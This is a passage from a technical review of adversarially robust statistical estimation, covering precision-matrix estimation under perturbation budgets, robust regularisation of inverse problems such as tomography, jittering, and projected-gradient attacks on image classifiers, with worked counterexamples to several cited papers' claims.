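Xie claims that the per-example problem with Euclidean perturbations is equivalent to Wasserstein shrinkage at the same radius. A one-variable example with samples 0 and 2 and a budget of 1 refutes this. The per-example adversary moves the samples to 1 (or $-1$) and 3, so the worst mean square is $(1+9)/2=5$ and the estimated precision is $1/5$. The average-budget adversary leaves the first sample at 0 and moves the second by $\sqrt2$, to 3.41, so the worst mean square is $(\sqrt2+1)^2\approx5.83$ and the estimated precision is about $1/5.83$.

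The proof fails because the average budget sets a single multiplier for all samples. At precision $c$, that multiplier is $2.41c$, but the sample at 2 requires $\lambda=3c$ and the sample at 0 requires $\lambda=c$.

No change of radius makes the two problems equivalent in general. The Wasserstein estimate depends on the data only through $S$, but the per-example estimate also depends on how the variance is spread over the samples. Samples of $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ have the same mean square as 0 and 2 but a different per-example estimate, $1/5.83$. Xie's own expansion for small budgets also contradicts the equivalence. With one variable, it gives a first-order increase of $2\varepsilon c$ times the mean absolute value, while the increase in the Wasserstein problem is $2\varepsilon c$ times the root mean square. As in regression, a per-example budget corresponds to an ∞-Wasserstein ball. The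 version of Xie's paper dated March 25, 2026 still states the equivalence.

How much the mistake matters depends on the data. For one Gaussian variable with variance 1 and a budget of 1, the worst mean square is about 3.6 with a per-example budget and 4 with an average budget. If one sample out of 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, the values are 2.2 and 4. The gap can't be much larger than that, even with many variables. A per-example adversary can push every sample by $\varepsilon$ along the leading eigenvector of $C$, choosing the sign that does not reduce the loss. This achieves at least half of the average-budget adversary's worst quadratic term. The geometric mean of the estimated variances along the principal directions therefore differs by at most a factor of two between the two problems.

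### An upper bound for entrywise perturbations

If the adversary may change every entry of a sample by up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation ball is a cube and the inner maximisation is NP-hard. The maximum-cut problem from the first section is a special case, with $x=0$ and $C=M^\top M$. Adding a small multiple of the identity makes $C$ positive definite and adds only a constant to the objective at the corners of the cube. In *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020) give low-precision computing as one motivation for such an adversary, and propose an efficient algorithm for estimating the leading principal components under these perturbations.

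Xie replaces the hard maximisation with an upper bound. Expanding the square gives

$$(x+\delta)^\top C(x+\delta)=x^\top Cx+2\,\delta\cdot Cx+\delta^\top C\delta .$$

1. Maximise the linear and quadratic terms separately. The result is an upper bound because the two maxima may require different perturbations.
2. The linear term has the exact maximum $2\varepsilon\|Cx\|_1$, by the dual norm.
3. Since no entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the quadratic term is at most $\varepsilon^2\sum_{j,k}|C_{jk}|$.
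4. By the triangle inequality, $\|Cx\|_1\le\sum_{j,k}|C_{jk}||x_k|$, where $x_k$ is the $k$-th entry of the sample.

Let $m_k$ be the mean of $|x_k|$ over the samples. Averaging, and using the symmetry of $C$, gives the surrogate

$$-\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_i x_i^\top Cx_i+\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}|C_{jk}|,\qquad w_{jk}=\varepsilon(m_j+m_k)+\varepsilon^2 .$$

The surrogate is the usual $\ell_1$ method with a separate weight for every entry, and existing software can solve it. It is also the exact robust loss for a stronger adversary that can change each entry of the sample covariance matrix independently by up to $w_{jk}$.

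This second interpretation explains why the weights grow with the scale of the variables. The sample covariance averages products $x_jx_k$, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in one factor changes the product by $\varepsilon$ times the other factor. The same error can therefore change an entry more when its variables are large.

The comparison changes when each variable is measured in units of its own standard deviation. The table compares Xie's weights with a constant $\ell_1$ penalty of 0.17, for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and Gaussian variables with standard deviations of 1 or 10.

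| Standard deviations of the pair | Xie's weight | Xie's weight, standardised | Constant penalty, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.017 |
| 10 and 10 | 1.61 | 0.016 | 0.0017 |

In standardised units, both methods penalise links between variables with smaller spreads more heavily. The constant penalty varies by a factor of 100 and Xie's by about 10, so the new weights remove only part of the dependence on scale. Some dependence is appropriate under this threat, because an error of 0.1 is relatively larger for a variable with a smaller spread.

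### How loose the bound is

If $C$ is diagonal, all four steps are exact, so the surrogate solves the one-variable problem correctly and gives $1/5$ for samples 0 and 2. Only off-diagonal entries cause the gap. For example, let $x=(1,1)$ and let $C$ have diagonal entries $1$ and off-diagonal entries $-0.5$.

| | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 1 | 1 |
| True worst case | 1.21 | 4 |
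| Bound after steps 1 to 3 | 1.23 | 6 |
| Bound after step 4 | 1.63 | 10 |

For small budgets, nearly all of the looseness comes from step 4, which ignores cancellation between the terms of $Cx$. This looseness can be large when the variables are strongly correlated. One of Xie's test models is a chain of 20 variables with the same entries as the three-variable example above. For this model, at the true precision matrix, the first-order part of the surrogate's penalty is 5.2 times the first-order damage the adversary can cause.

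Step 3 matters more for large budgets. For the triangle graph with $x=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it gives 12, while the true value is 8. With $d$ variables, it can overestimate the quadratic term by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, but never by more than $\sqrt{2d}$.

Tighter convex surrogates are available. One comes from stopping after step 3, where the bound is already convex because the average of $\|Cx_i\|_1$ is convex in $C$. This bound is much better for small budgets, but the entrywise penalty, which produces the zeros, then has a weight of only $\varepsilon^2$. Another surrogate replaces each inner maximisation with a semidefinite relaxation. This stays within a constant factor of the true maximum in any dimension, but it requires a matrix of about $d\times d$ unknowns for every sample.

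The full surrogate bounds the robust loss under every $\ell_p$ budget of radius $\varepsilon$, since all these balls lie inside the cube. However, Xie drops the penalty on the diagonal entries for the recovery theorem and the experiments, and the objective is no longer an upper bound. In the one-variable example, the only entry is on the diagonal, so dropping its penalty gives the ordinary estimate of $1/2$, with no protection against perturbations.

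### When the estimate finds the true zeros

Xie proves that the version without a diagonal penalty can recover the zeros of the true precision matrix even when there are more variables than samples. The budget must be a suitable constant times $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$. If no row of the matrix has more than $r$ nonzero entries, the number of samples must be at least of order $r^2\log d$, with constants that depend on the covariance matrix. With high probability, the estimate is exactly zero wherever the true matrix is, and its largest entrywise error is of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$. The estimate also has the correct signs for the nonzero entries if the smallest of these in absolute value is a sufficiently large multiple of this error.

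The theorem also needs an incoherence condition, which limits how far errors in the nonzero entries spill over to the zeros. Let $A_{es}$ measure the spillover from a nonzero position $s$ to a zero position $e$, and let $w_s$ and $w_e$ be the weights at those positions, computed from the true distribution (diagonal positions have weight zero). The condition is that, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

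$$\sum_s|A_{es}|\frac{w_s}{w_e}\le1-\alpha\qquad\text{for every zero position } e .$$

For the ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty the weights are equal, so the condition limits the unweighted sum of $|A_{es}|$. Xie compares upper bounds on this sum and the weighted one. Let $R$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest standard deviation, and let $a$ be the largest sum of spillovers after every variable is divided by its standard deviation. The unweighted sum is at most $R^2a$, and the weighted sum is at most $1.05\,Ra$ when $\varepsilon$ is below about 8% of the smallest standard deviation.

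A smaller upper bound suggests that the new condition is easier to meet when scales differ, but it does not prove this for any particular matrix. Standardising the variables first is a simpler way to deal with different scales. $R$ then becomes 1, and the ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty needs only $a<1$. On theoretical grounds, standardisation should therefore be the main competitor.

### How fast the budget should shrink

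A fixed budget biases the estimate however large the sample size $n$ is, so Xie shrinks the budget as $\varepsilon=\eta n^{-\gamma}$, with the number of variables fixed. For one variable with variance 1, the per-example problem overestimates the variance by about $1.6\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, while the sampling error of an ordinary variance estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.014 with 10,000 samples.

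| $\gamma$ | Budget | Bias | Compared with the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 12 times as large |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.016 | about the same |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | about a ninth |

Xie proves the general pattern. For $\gamma<1/2$ the bias dominates, and the total error shrinks only like $n^{-\gamma}$. At $\gamma=1/2$, the bias and the sampling error both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The exact problem then has a normal limiting distribution with a shifted mean, while the surrogate has a non-normal one that allows exact zeros. For $\gamma>1/2$ the bias becomes negligible, and both estimates behave like maximum likelihood. (The printed theorem for the surrogate weights the penalty by each variable's variance, but the proof gives the standard deviation.)

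Xie concludes that accuracy and perturbation do not conflict when $\gamma>1/2$, which is true only because the protection also disappears as the sample grows. The budget shrinks, so an adversary whose strength does not depend on the sample size will soon exceed it.

A rapidly shrinking radius can still be useful against sampling error. In simulations with 20 variables, Nguyen and colleagues found that the radius with the lowest error shrank roughly like $n^{-0.61}$ to $n^{-0.68}$, depending on how many nonzero entries the matrix had. This is slightly faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the radius can shrink while their Wasserstein ball still contains the true distribution with a given probability. As in regression, the best radius for estimation is smaller than the one such a guarantee requires.

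### Experiments

In the same simulations, Nguyen and colleagues compared Wasserstein shrinkage with the $\ell_1$ penalty and with linear shrinkage, which moves the sample covariances towards zero by a common factor. They used 10 to 60 samples and 100 trials per setting. Wasserstein shrinkage had the lowest error throughout, by a clear margin over linear shrinkage and a smaller one over the $\ell_1$ penalty. However, they tuned each method using the true covariance matrix, which is unknown in practice.

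They then tuned the methods by cross-validation and used the estimates to classify tissue samples from gene measurements. Wasserstein shrinkage was best or tied for best in six of eight comparisons. Its largest lead over both competitors was three patients, on leukaemia data with 80 or 100 genes, where it classified 31 of the 34 test patients correctly (91.2%) and the other two methods 28 (82.4%).

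Xie's experiments cover only the entrywise surrogate. In simulations with 20 variables, 30 to 70 samples and six patterns of links, the surrogate was about as accurate as the ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty and about as good at finding the zeros. To test robustness, Xie fitted a matrix $C$ to clean data, moved every entry of a new data set by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $Cx$, and refitted both methods to the result. This direction maximises the linear term of the loss, so it is nearly the worst one for small perturbations. The surrogate's estimates were closer to the truth than the $\ell_1$ penalty's in most settings, although its budget had been tuned on clean data and not set to match the size of the perturbation.

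Another set of simulations includes the $\ell_1$ penalty on standardised variables. The table shows the results for variables arranged in a circle, each linked to its two neighbours. The score is the Matthews correlation between true and estimated links, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for random guessing.

| Samples | Surrogate | $\ell_1$ penalty | $\ell_1$ penalty, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
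| 20 | 0.310 | 0.181 | 0.320 |
| 30 | 0.363 | 0.283 | 0.381 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.346 |

The surrogate performs much better than the unstandardised penalty. Standardisation removes nearly all of this advantage, as the incoherence bounds suggest, and the standardised penalty narrowly beats the surrogate in two of the three rows.

Xie also used the genes with the highest variance to classify 72 leukaemia patients into two types of the disease. Xie tuned the methods for accuracy in one set of runs, with 50 repeats of the cross-validation, and for the Matthews correlation in another, with 100 repeats.

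| Genes | First set: surrogate | First set: $\ell_1$ | Second set: surrogate | Second set: $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.8% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| 40 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 92.7% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 60 | 92.9% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% |

The surrogate is ahead in every row, but only one of the ten differences is larger than 1.4 percentage points, the equivalent of one patient. The repetitions reuse the same 72 patients, so the small standard errors that Xie reports don't show how the methods would compare on new patients. Xie had also scaled every gene to unit variance, which makes the surrogate's weights nearly equal, so the small gains did not come from its adjustment for different scales.

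## Inverse problems in which the learner chooses the regularisation

Inverting a covariance matrix magnifies errors in its small eigenvalues, and medical imaging has the same difficulty. In computed tomography, a scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much of each ray gets through. A computer must then find the image that explains these readings. This is an inverse problem, which means recovering a signal $x$ from measurements $y=Ax+e$, where $A$ is a known linear map and $e$ is the measurement error.

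The singular value decomposition splits the problem into separate modes. If $x_n$, $y_n$ and $e_n$ are the components of the signal, the measurement and the error in mode $n$, then $y_n=\sigma_nx_n+e_n$, where $\sigma_n$ is the singular value. Plain inversion divides $y_n$ by $\sigma_n$ and returns $x_n+e_n/\sigma_n$. With a singular value of 0.01, a measurement error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1 in the recovered signal.

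Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, let the learner replace $1/\sigma_n$ with a coefficient $g_n$ of its choice. The estimate is $g_ny_n$, and its error is

$$(1-\sigma_ng_n)\,x_n-g_ne_n ,$$

up to sign. A smaller coefficient damps the measurement error but also shrinks the signal. The adversary chooses $e$ after seeing the signal and the coefficients, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all modes.

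Choosing the coefficients $g_n$ amounts to choosing a regulariser. Minimising $\|Ax-y\|_2^2+\sum_nw_nx_n^2$ gives $g_n=\sigma_n/(\sigma_n^2+w_n)$, so every coefficient between 0 and $1/\sigma_n$ corresponds to a ridge penalty with weight $w_n$ on mode $n$.

### The coefficients for random noise

Suppose first that there is no adversary. The error has mean zero and variance $\tau_n^2$ in mode $n$ and is independent of the signal, whose mean square in that mode is $q_n$. The expected squared error is $(1-\sigma_ng_n)^2q_n+g_n^2\tau_n^2$, and the best coefficient is

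$$g_n=\frac{\sigma_nq_n}{\sigma_n^2q_n+\tau_n^2}.$$

The penalty weight is therefore $\tau_n^2/q_n$, the ratio of noise to signal. *Data-Driven Filter Design for Flexible and Noise-Robust Tomographic Imaging* (2026) interprets a learned tomography filter in the same way, as a gain for each singular value that damps the modes most affected by noise.

For a mode with singular value 0.5, mean square 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.45, the coefficient is 1.10, compared with 2 for plain inversion.

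### A Euclidean budget caps the coefficients

Now let the adversary choose any error with $\|e\|_2\le\varepsilon$ for each signal. Burger and colleagues prove that the resulting min-max problem has a solution, but they know of no closed form. They study it through an upper bound. Since $(a-b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, the robust loss is at most

$$2\sum_n(1-\sigma_ng_n)^2q_n+2\varepsilon^2\max_ng_n^2 .$$

This bound is easy to minimise. Fix the largest coefficient allowed, $r$. The second term then gives no reason to keep any coefficient below $r$, so each should be as close to $1/\sigma_n$ as possible:

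$$g_n=\min(r,\,1/\sigma_n).$$

The learner inverts the strong modes exactly and gives all the weak ones the same coefficient. It then has only the number $r$ left to choose.

The cap also explains why the method converges, meaning that its worst-case error goes to zero with the budget. With $r=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, the second term is $2\varepsilon$. In the first term, modes with $\sigma_n\ge\sqrt\varepsilon$ contribute nothing, and every other mode contributes at most $2q_n$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, fewer modes remain in the sum, and their total goes to zero because the signal has finite mean energy. The optimal coefficients do at least as well as these, so their worst-case error also goes to zero. Plain inversion does not converge when there are infinitely many modes and the singular values approach zero, because its coefficients are unbounded and its worst-case error is infinite for every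 positive budget.

If $\sigma_n=1/n$ and $q_n=1/n^2$, the bound also shows that a cap of $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ makes the worst squared error at most of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For random noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every mode, the corresponding theorem of Burger and colleagues gives the slower rate $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. This noise is not adversarial, but it affects infinitely many modes, so its total energy is unlimited. Rates for the two kinds of error are not interchangeable. *Iterated Lavrentiev regularization under random noise* (2026) likewise points out that a lower bound for worst-case errors doesn't show what is optimal for Gaussian noise.

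### A separate limit for each mode

To get a closed form, Burger and colleagues replace the Euclidean ball with the condition $|e_n|\le\varepsilon$ for every mode. This condition defines a cube whose edges line up with the modes, so the adversary can solve a separate problem in each, even though a cube-shaped budget made the inner maximisation NP-hard for models with several outputs. A limit on the error of each physical detector would generally not line up with the modes.

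In each mode the adversary chooses the sign of $e_n$ that adds to the existing error. Coefficients below 0 or above $1/\sigma_n$ only increase the loss, so we can assume $0\le g_n\le1/\sigma_n$. If $a_n$ is the mean absolute value of the signal in mode $n$, the mode's contribution to the robust loss is

$$(1-\sigma_ng_n)^2q_n+2\varepsilon(1-\sigma_ng_n)g_na_n+\varepsilon^2g_n^2 .$$

This function is convex in $g_n$, so its slopes at the two ends determine where the minimum lies. At $g_n=0$ the slope is $2(\varepsilon a_n-\sigma_nq_n)$. If it is not negative, zero is optimal. At $g_n=1/\sigma_n$ the slope is $2\varepsilon(\varepsilon/\sigma_n-a_n)$. If it is not positive, plain inversion is optimal. Otherwise the minimum is where the derivative vanishes. Together these cases give

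$$g_n=\begin{cases}\dfrac1{\sigma_n}&\text{if }\ \dfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_n}\le a_n,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\sigma_nq_n-\varepsilon a_n}{\sigma_n^2q_n-2\varepsilon\sigma_na_n+\varepsilon^2}&\text{if }\ a_n<\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_n}<\dfrac{q_n}{a_n},\\[2ex]0&\text{if }\ \dfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_n}\ge\dfrac{q_n}{a_n}.\end{cases}$$

The ratio $\varepsilon/\sigma_n$ is the largest error that plain inversion can produce in the mode. The learner leaves the mode undamped if this error is at most the signal's mean absolute value, and discards it if the error is much larger. If the signal component always has the same absolute value, then $a_n=q_n/a_n$, the middle range disappears, and the coefficient jumps from $1/\sigma_n$ to zero.

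The earlier mode has singular value 0.5 and mean square 1. Suppose its mean absolute value is 0.8, close to the value for a Gaussian component. With a budget of 0.45, the ratio of budget to singular value is 0.9, between the thresholds of 0.8 and 1.25. The coefficient is $(0.5-0.36)/(0.25-0.36+0.2025)\approx1.51$.

| Budget | Robust coefficient | Coefficient for random noise of the same mean square |
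|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 1.72 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 0.45 | 1.51 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.78 |

When the budget is small, the robust learner damps less than the ordinary one. Damping leaves part of the signal unrecovered, and the adversary can always add to that error, whereas random noise cancels it as often as it adds to it. With a small budget, it is better to avoid this error by not damping. This is also why the robust regression solution could fit the data exactly at small budgets. The two coefficients cross at $\varepsilon=\sigma_n\sqrt{q_n}$, where the error and the signal have equal energy in the measurement.

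In this mode the robust coefficient brings little benefit. At a budget of 0.45, the worst-case loss is 0.79 with the robust coefficient, 0.80 with the random-noise coefficient and 0.81 with plain inversion. If the error is random, the expected losses are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.81, in the same order. Compared with the random-noise coefficient, the robust coefficient lowers the worst-case loss by about 2% but raises the expected loss under random noise by 17%.

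Burger and colleagues also state that this method converges for any distribution of test signals with finite mean energy, whatever the training signals were. The proof needs only the added condition that every mode has a nonzero mean square in training, which they omit from this theorem but assume in their convergence theorem for random noise. If a mode never occurs in the training signals, its coefficient is zero at every budget, so the method removes that mode from any test signal that contains it, however small the measurement error is.

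### An average budget can be weaker or stronger

In the earlier sections, an average budget made the adversary stronger than a per-example budget of the same radius. Burger and colleagues remark that the order is reversed for their Euclidean problem. If the adversary chooses the distribution of noise that is independent of the signal and has mean squared length at most $\varepsilon^2$, the loss is no larger than in the worst-case problem. A method that converges against the worst case therefore also converges against all such noise.

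When the noise has mean zero and is independent of the signal, the cross term between the remaining signal error and the noise averages to zero. The adversary can then do no more than put all the noise energy into the mode with the largest coefficient, which adds $\varepsilon^2\max_ng_n^2$ to the loss. The worst-case adversary, whose noise can depend on the signal, can add the same amount and also choose the sign that makes the cross term positive.

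If the adversary can see the signal, the average budget again makes it stronger than the per-example budget does. For the mode above with $g=1$ and a budget of 0.45, the loss is 0.45 for independent noise, 0.81 for the per-example adversary and 0.90 for an average-budget adversary that sees the signal.

Van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, study an adversary of this last kind, which may perturb the measurements but not the true signals. They argue that this models measurement errors more realistically than a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution, which also lets the adversary change the signals. As in other average-budget problems, the same multiplier $\lambda$ applies to all signals.

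For the coefficients $g_n$, this single multiplier leads to an almost explicit solution. The robust loss is the minimum over $\lambda\ge\max_ng_n^2$ of

$$\lambda\varepsilon^2+\sum_n\frac{q_n(1-\sigma_ng_n)^2}{1-g_n^2/\lambda}.$$

Minimising over the coefficients first gives

$$g_n=\min\Big(\lambda\sigma_n,\ \frac1{\sigma_n}\Big),$$

and $\lambda$ then minimises $\lambda\varepsilon^2+\sum_nq_n\max(0,\,1-\lambda\sigma_n^2)$, a convex function of one variable. As with the cap, the learner inverts strong modes exactly. But the coefficients of weak modes now *fall* in proportion to the singular value, so the constant cap is a feature of the upper bound and not of the optimal solution.

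Take three modes with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, signal components that are always $1$ or $-1$, and a Euclidean budget of 0.45. Every signal then has the same multiplier, so the per-example and average budgets give the same loss.

| Method | Coefficients | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inversion | 1, 2, 10 | 20.25 |
| Minimiser of the upper bound | 1, 1.30, 1.30 | 2.32 |
| Closed form for separate limits of 0.45 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.81 |
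| Exact solution | 1, 2, 0.4 | 1.77 |

The closed form does well here, but it can regularise far too much when there are many weak modes. With 100 modes of singular value 0.1, it discards all of them and has a squared error of 100. Plain inversion has a worst-case squared error of 20.25, because a Euclidean adversary can't use its full budget in every mode at once.

### A learned inverse in experiments

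For a reconstruction that need not be linear, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues prove the upper bound

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\varepsilon L\Big)^2,$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the reconstruction can amplify a change in the measurement. If the adversary may also perturb the signals, $\sqrt{1+L^2}$ replaces $L$, which makes little difference when $L$ is large. So restricting the adversary to the measurements matters least in badly conditioned problems, where robustness is most needed.

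Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues learned a linear reconstruction that differentiates signals made of 5 or 10 sine waves. The singular values of the learned matrix dropped sharply after the fifth or tenth, so the method seemed to have found the number of waves in the data. The drop more likely comes from the algorithm, which approximates the adversary by drawing Gaussian noise around each measurement. With this noise, every unnecessary coefficient increases the loss. The paper instead explains the drop by the penalty on $L$, which for a linear reconstruction is the largest singular value. But in directions that contain no signal, any coefficient up to that value leaves the bound unchanged, so the penalty gives no reason for those coefficients to shrink.

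They also trained networks on 3,500 tomography images. The robust network had a lower error than an ordinary one, and the gap grew as the photon count fell from 1,000 to 30. But they trained the ordinary network only on noise at a count of 1,000, the mildest level in the test, so this mismatch may explain part of the gap. An ordinary network trained with stronger noise would be a more informative comparison. The test noise was also random, so the experiment did not measure the worst case.

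### Added random noise as a surrogate for the adversary

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) ask in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* whether random noise can replace the adversary. In jittering, the learner adds fresh Gaussian noise to the measurements at every training step and minimises the ordinary squared error, so no inner maximisation is needed.

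They first study denoising, where $A$ is the identity. The signals are Gaussian and lie in a subspace with many dimensions. Let the signal have mean energy $s^2$ and the ordinary measurement noise have energy $t^2$ within the subspace. The best linear estimator projects the measurement onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor $\alpha$. The adversary adds an error of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the remaining error, so for large dimensions the robust loss is

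$$\Big(\alpha\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2s^2+\alpha^2t^2}\Big)^2 .$$

For $\varepsilon<s$ its minimiser is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{s^2+t^2}\left(s^2-\frac{\varepsilon st}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

and for $\varepsilon\ge s$ the best estimate is zero. Jittering with added noise of energy $j^2$ in the subspace gives $\alpha=s^2/(s^2+t^2+j^2)$. For every $\varepsilon<s$, some $j$ makes the two factors equal, and Krainovic and colleagues give it explicitly.

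With $s=1$, $t=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor is 0.68 for the robust estimator and 0.86 for the ordinary one. Using the robust estimator lowers the worst-case squared error from 0.64 to 0.58 but raises the error without an attack from 0.14 to 0.18. Jittering gives the same estimator when the added noise has energy 0.31, slightly more than the adversary's 0.25.

The match is exact because the subspace has no preferred direction, so the learner has only one number to choose, which the jittering level controls. When the singular values of $A$ differ, the learner chooses a coefficient for each mode. Jittering adds the same penalty weight to every mode, so in general it can't reproduce all the robust coefficients. In the three-mode example, the best jittering level gives coefficients of about 0.85, 1.19 and 0.56 and a worst squared error of 1.93, compared with the optimum of 1.77.

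Krainovic and colleagues have only a conjecture for the optimal estimator when the singular values differ. They assume that in high dimensions nearly all signals need the same multiplier, which turns the per-example problem into the average-budget one. Without ordinary measurement noise, their formula reduces to $\min(\lambda\sigma_n,1/\sigma_n)$. As with the two Gaussian classes, high dimension alone does not guarantee that this assumption holds. But in simulations with 50-dimensional signals and either linearly or geometrically decaying singular values, adversarial training reached essentially the robust loss that the conjecture predicts, and jittering did slightly worse.

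They then trained U-nets, a common type of image-to-image network, to remove noise from photographs, to remove blur from photographs, and to reconstruct knee images from a quarter of the usual MRI measurements. They searched for perturbations using projected gradient ascent, so the measured losses are lower bounds on the true worst case.

For noise removal, jittering was as robust as adversarial training and had a lower error on unperturbed images. For the other two tasks, it was much more robust than standard training but less robust than adversarial training, as the linear theory suggests. It also produced smoother images than adversarial training at large perturbation levels. How closely jittering matches adversarial training may also depend on the kind of attack. Krainovic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a deblurring network trained with jittering remained sensitive to max-norm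 perturbations.

For noise removal, jittering and standard training each took 3.0 GPU hours, while adversarial training took 9.7. However, jittering's time excludes the search for the right noise level. Krainovic and colleagues trained networks at many levels and attacked each of them to find the best one, which can take more GPU time than a single adversarial training run. For noise removal, the explicit formula predicted the best level well, but only after they set the dimension of the signal subspace to 32,000, and nobody knows this dimension in advance for photographs.

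For a small noise variance $\sigma_w^2$ per measurement, jittering also approximately adds the penalty $\sigma_w^2\|J\|_F^2$ to the expected loss, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the reconstruction with respect to the measurement. For a linear reconstruction this is exact, and the penalty contains the sum of the squared coefficients, whereas the worst-case bound contains only the largest one. On greyscale photographs, training with this penalty instead of jittering gave similar robustness and less smoothing, but the ordinary error was slightly higher and each pass took about four times as long. Penalising the network's squared weights is equivalent to jittering in the linear model, but for the U-net it gave less robust and less accurate results.

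## Image classifiers with a fixed budget per image

Krainovic and colleagues had a formula for the worst measurement error for a linear reconstruction, but they had to search for it numerically for their neural networks. Image classifiers also need a numerical search. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits $z=f(x)$ into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_je^{z_j}$. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The adversary may add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ to each image. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget lets it change every colour value by up to 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

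### Projected gradient ascent

The standard search, projected gradient ascent, works as follows.

1. Start from a random image within the budget around the clean image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of norm one that has the largest inner product with $g$.
4. If the result is outside the budget, replace it with the nearest image within the budget around $x$.
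5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The norm of the budget determines the direction in step 3. For $g=(3,-4)$, the direction is $(1,-1)$ under the max-norm, $(0.6,-0.8)$ under the Euclidean norm and $(0,-1)$ under the $\ell_1$ norm. Under the max-norm, step 4 clips every entry of the perturbation to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

The ball in step 4 has to stay centred on the clean image. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) prints a version that centres it on the current image. With the paper's step size of 2/255 and budget of 8/255, that version would never clip anything, so ten steps could change a colour value by 20/255.

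Every image the search visits is within the budget, so the loss at that image is a lower bound on the robust loss. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it can be far too high. For one CIFAR-100 network that You and Lee trained, accuracy was 12.7% under ten steps of the search, 9.6% under twenty, and 7.4% under fifty steps with ten restarts. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, lowered it to 5.7%. According to *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust models, AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than almost all the evaluations in the original publications. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard accepts attacks designed for particular models.

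In adversarial training, the learner runs this search on every batch of images and then updates the network on the perturbed images, which takes much longer than ordinary training. In You and Lee's experiments with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, ordinary training took 0.57 hours and adversarial training with ten steps per image took 2.34 hours. Faster surrogates are meant to avoid most of this added time.

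### The first-order surrogate and confident networks

The simplest surrogate is the first-order approximation from the first section, the clean loss plus a penalty on the gradient:

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_* .$$

Under the max-norm, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method maximises the linear approximation exactly by taking a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image.

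The loss gradient, and therefore this penalty, also becomes small when the network is confident in the correct class. With two classes, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct logit minus the wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has dual norm $(1-p)\|w\|_*$, where $w$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image and $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by raising $p$, without making the margin less sensitive to perturbations.

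Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, add the second-order term for a max-norm budget, which gives

$$L+\varepsilon(1-p)\|w\|_1+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2p(1-p)\|w\|_1^2 .$$

If the network is linear throughout the ball, the exact worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)})$. The table compares the approximations with this value when the adversary can reduce the margin by 6.

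| Clean margin | Clean loss | First order | Second order | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.93 | 5.47 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.31 |

In the last row the adversary can reverse the prediction, but the first-order surrogate is only 0.05. Guo and colleagues use the same second-order expansion to estimate the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Their claim that this gives a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks is false, because at a margin of 5 their Euclidean formula gives a distance of $13.4/\|w\|_2$, while the true distance is $5/\|w\|_2$.

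### Three penalties on the Jacobian

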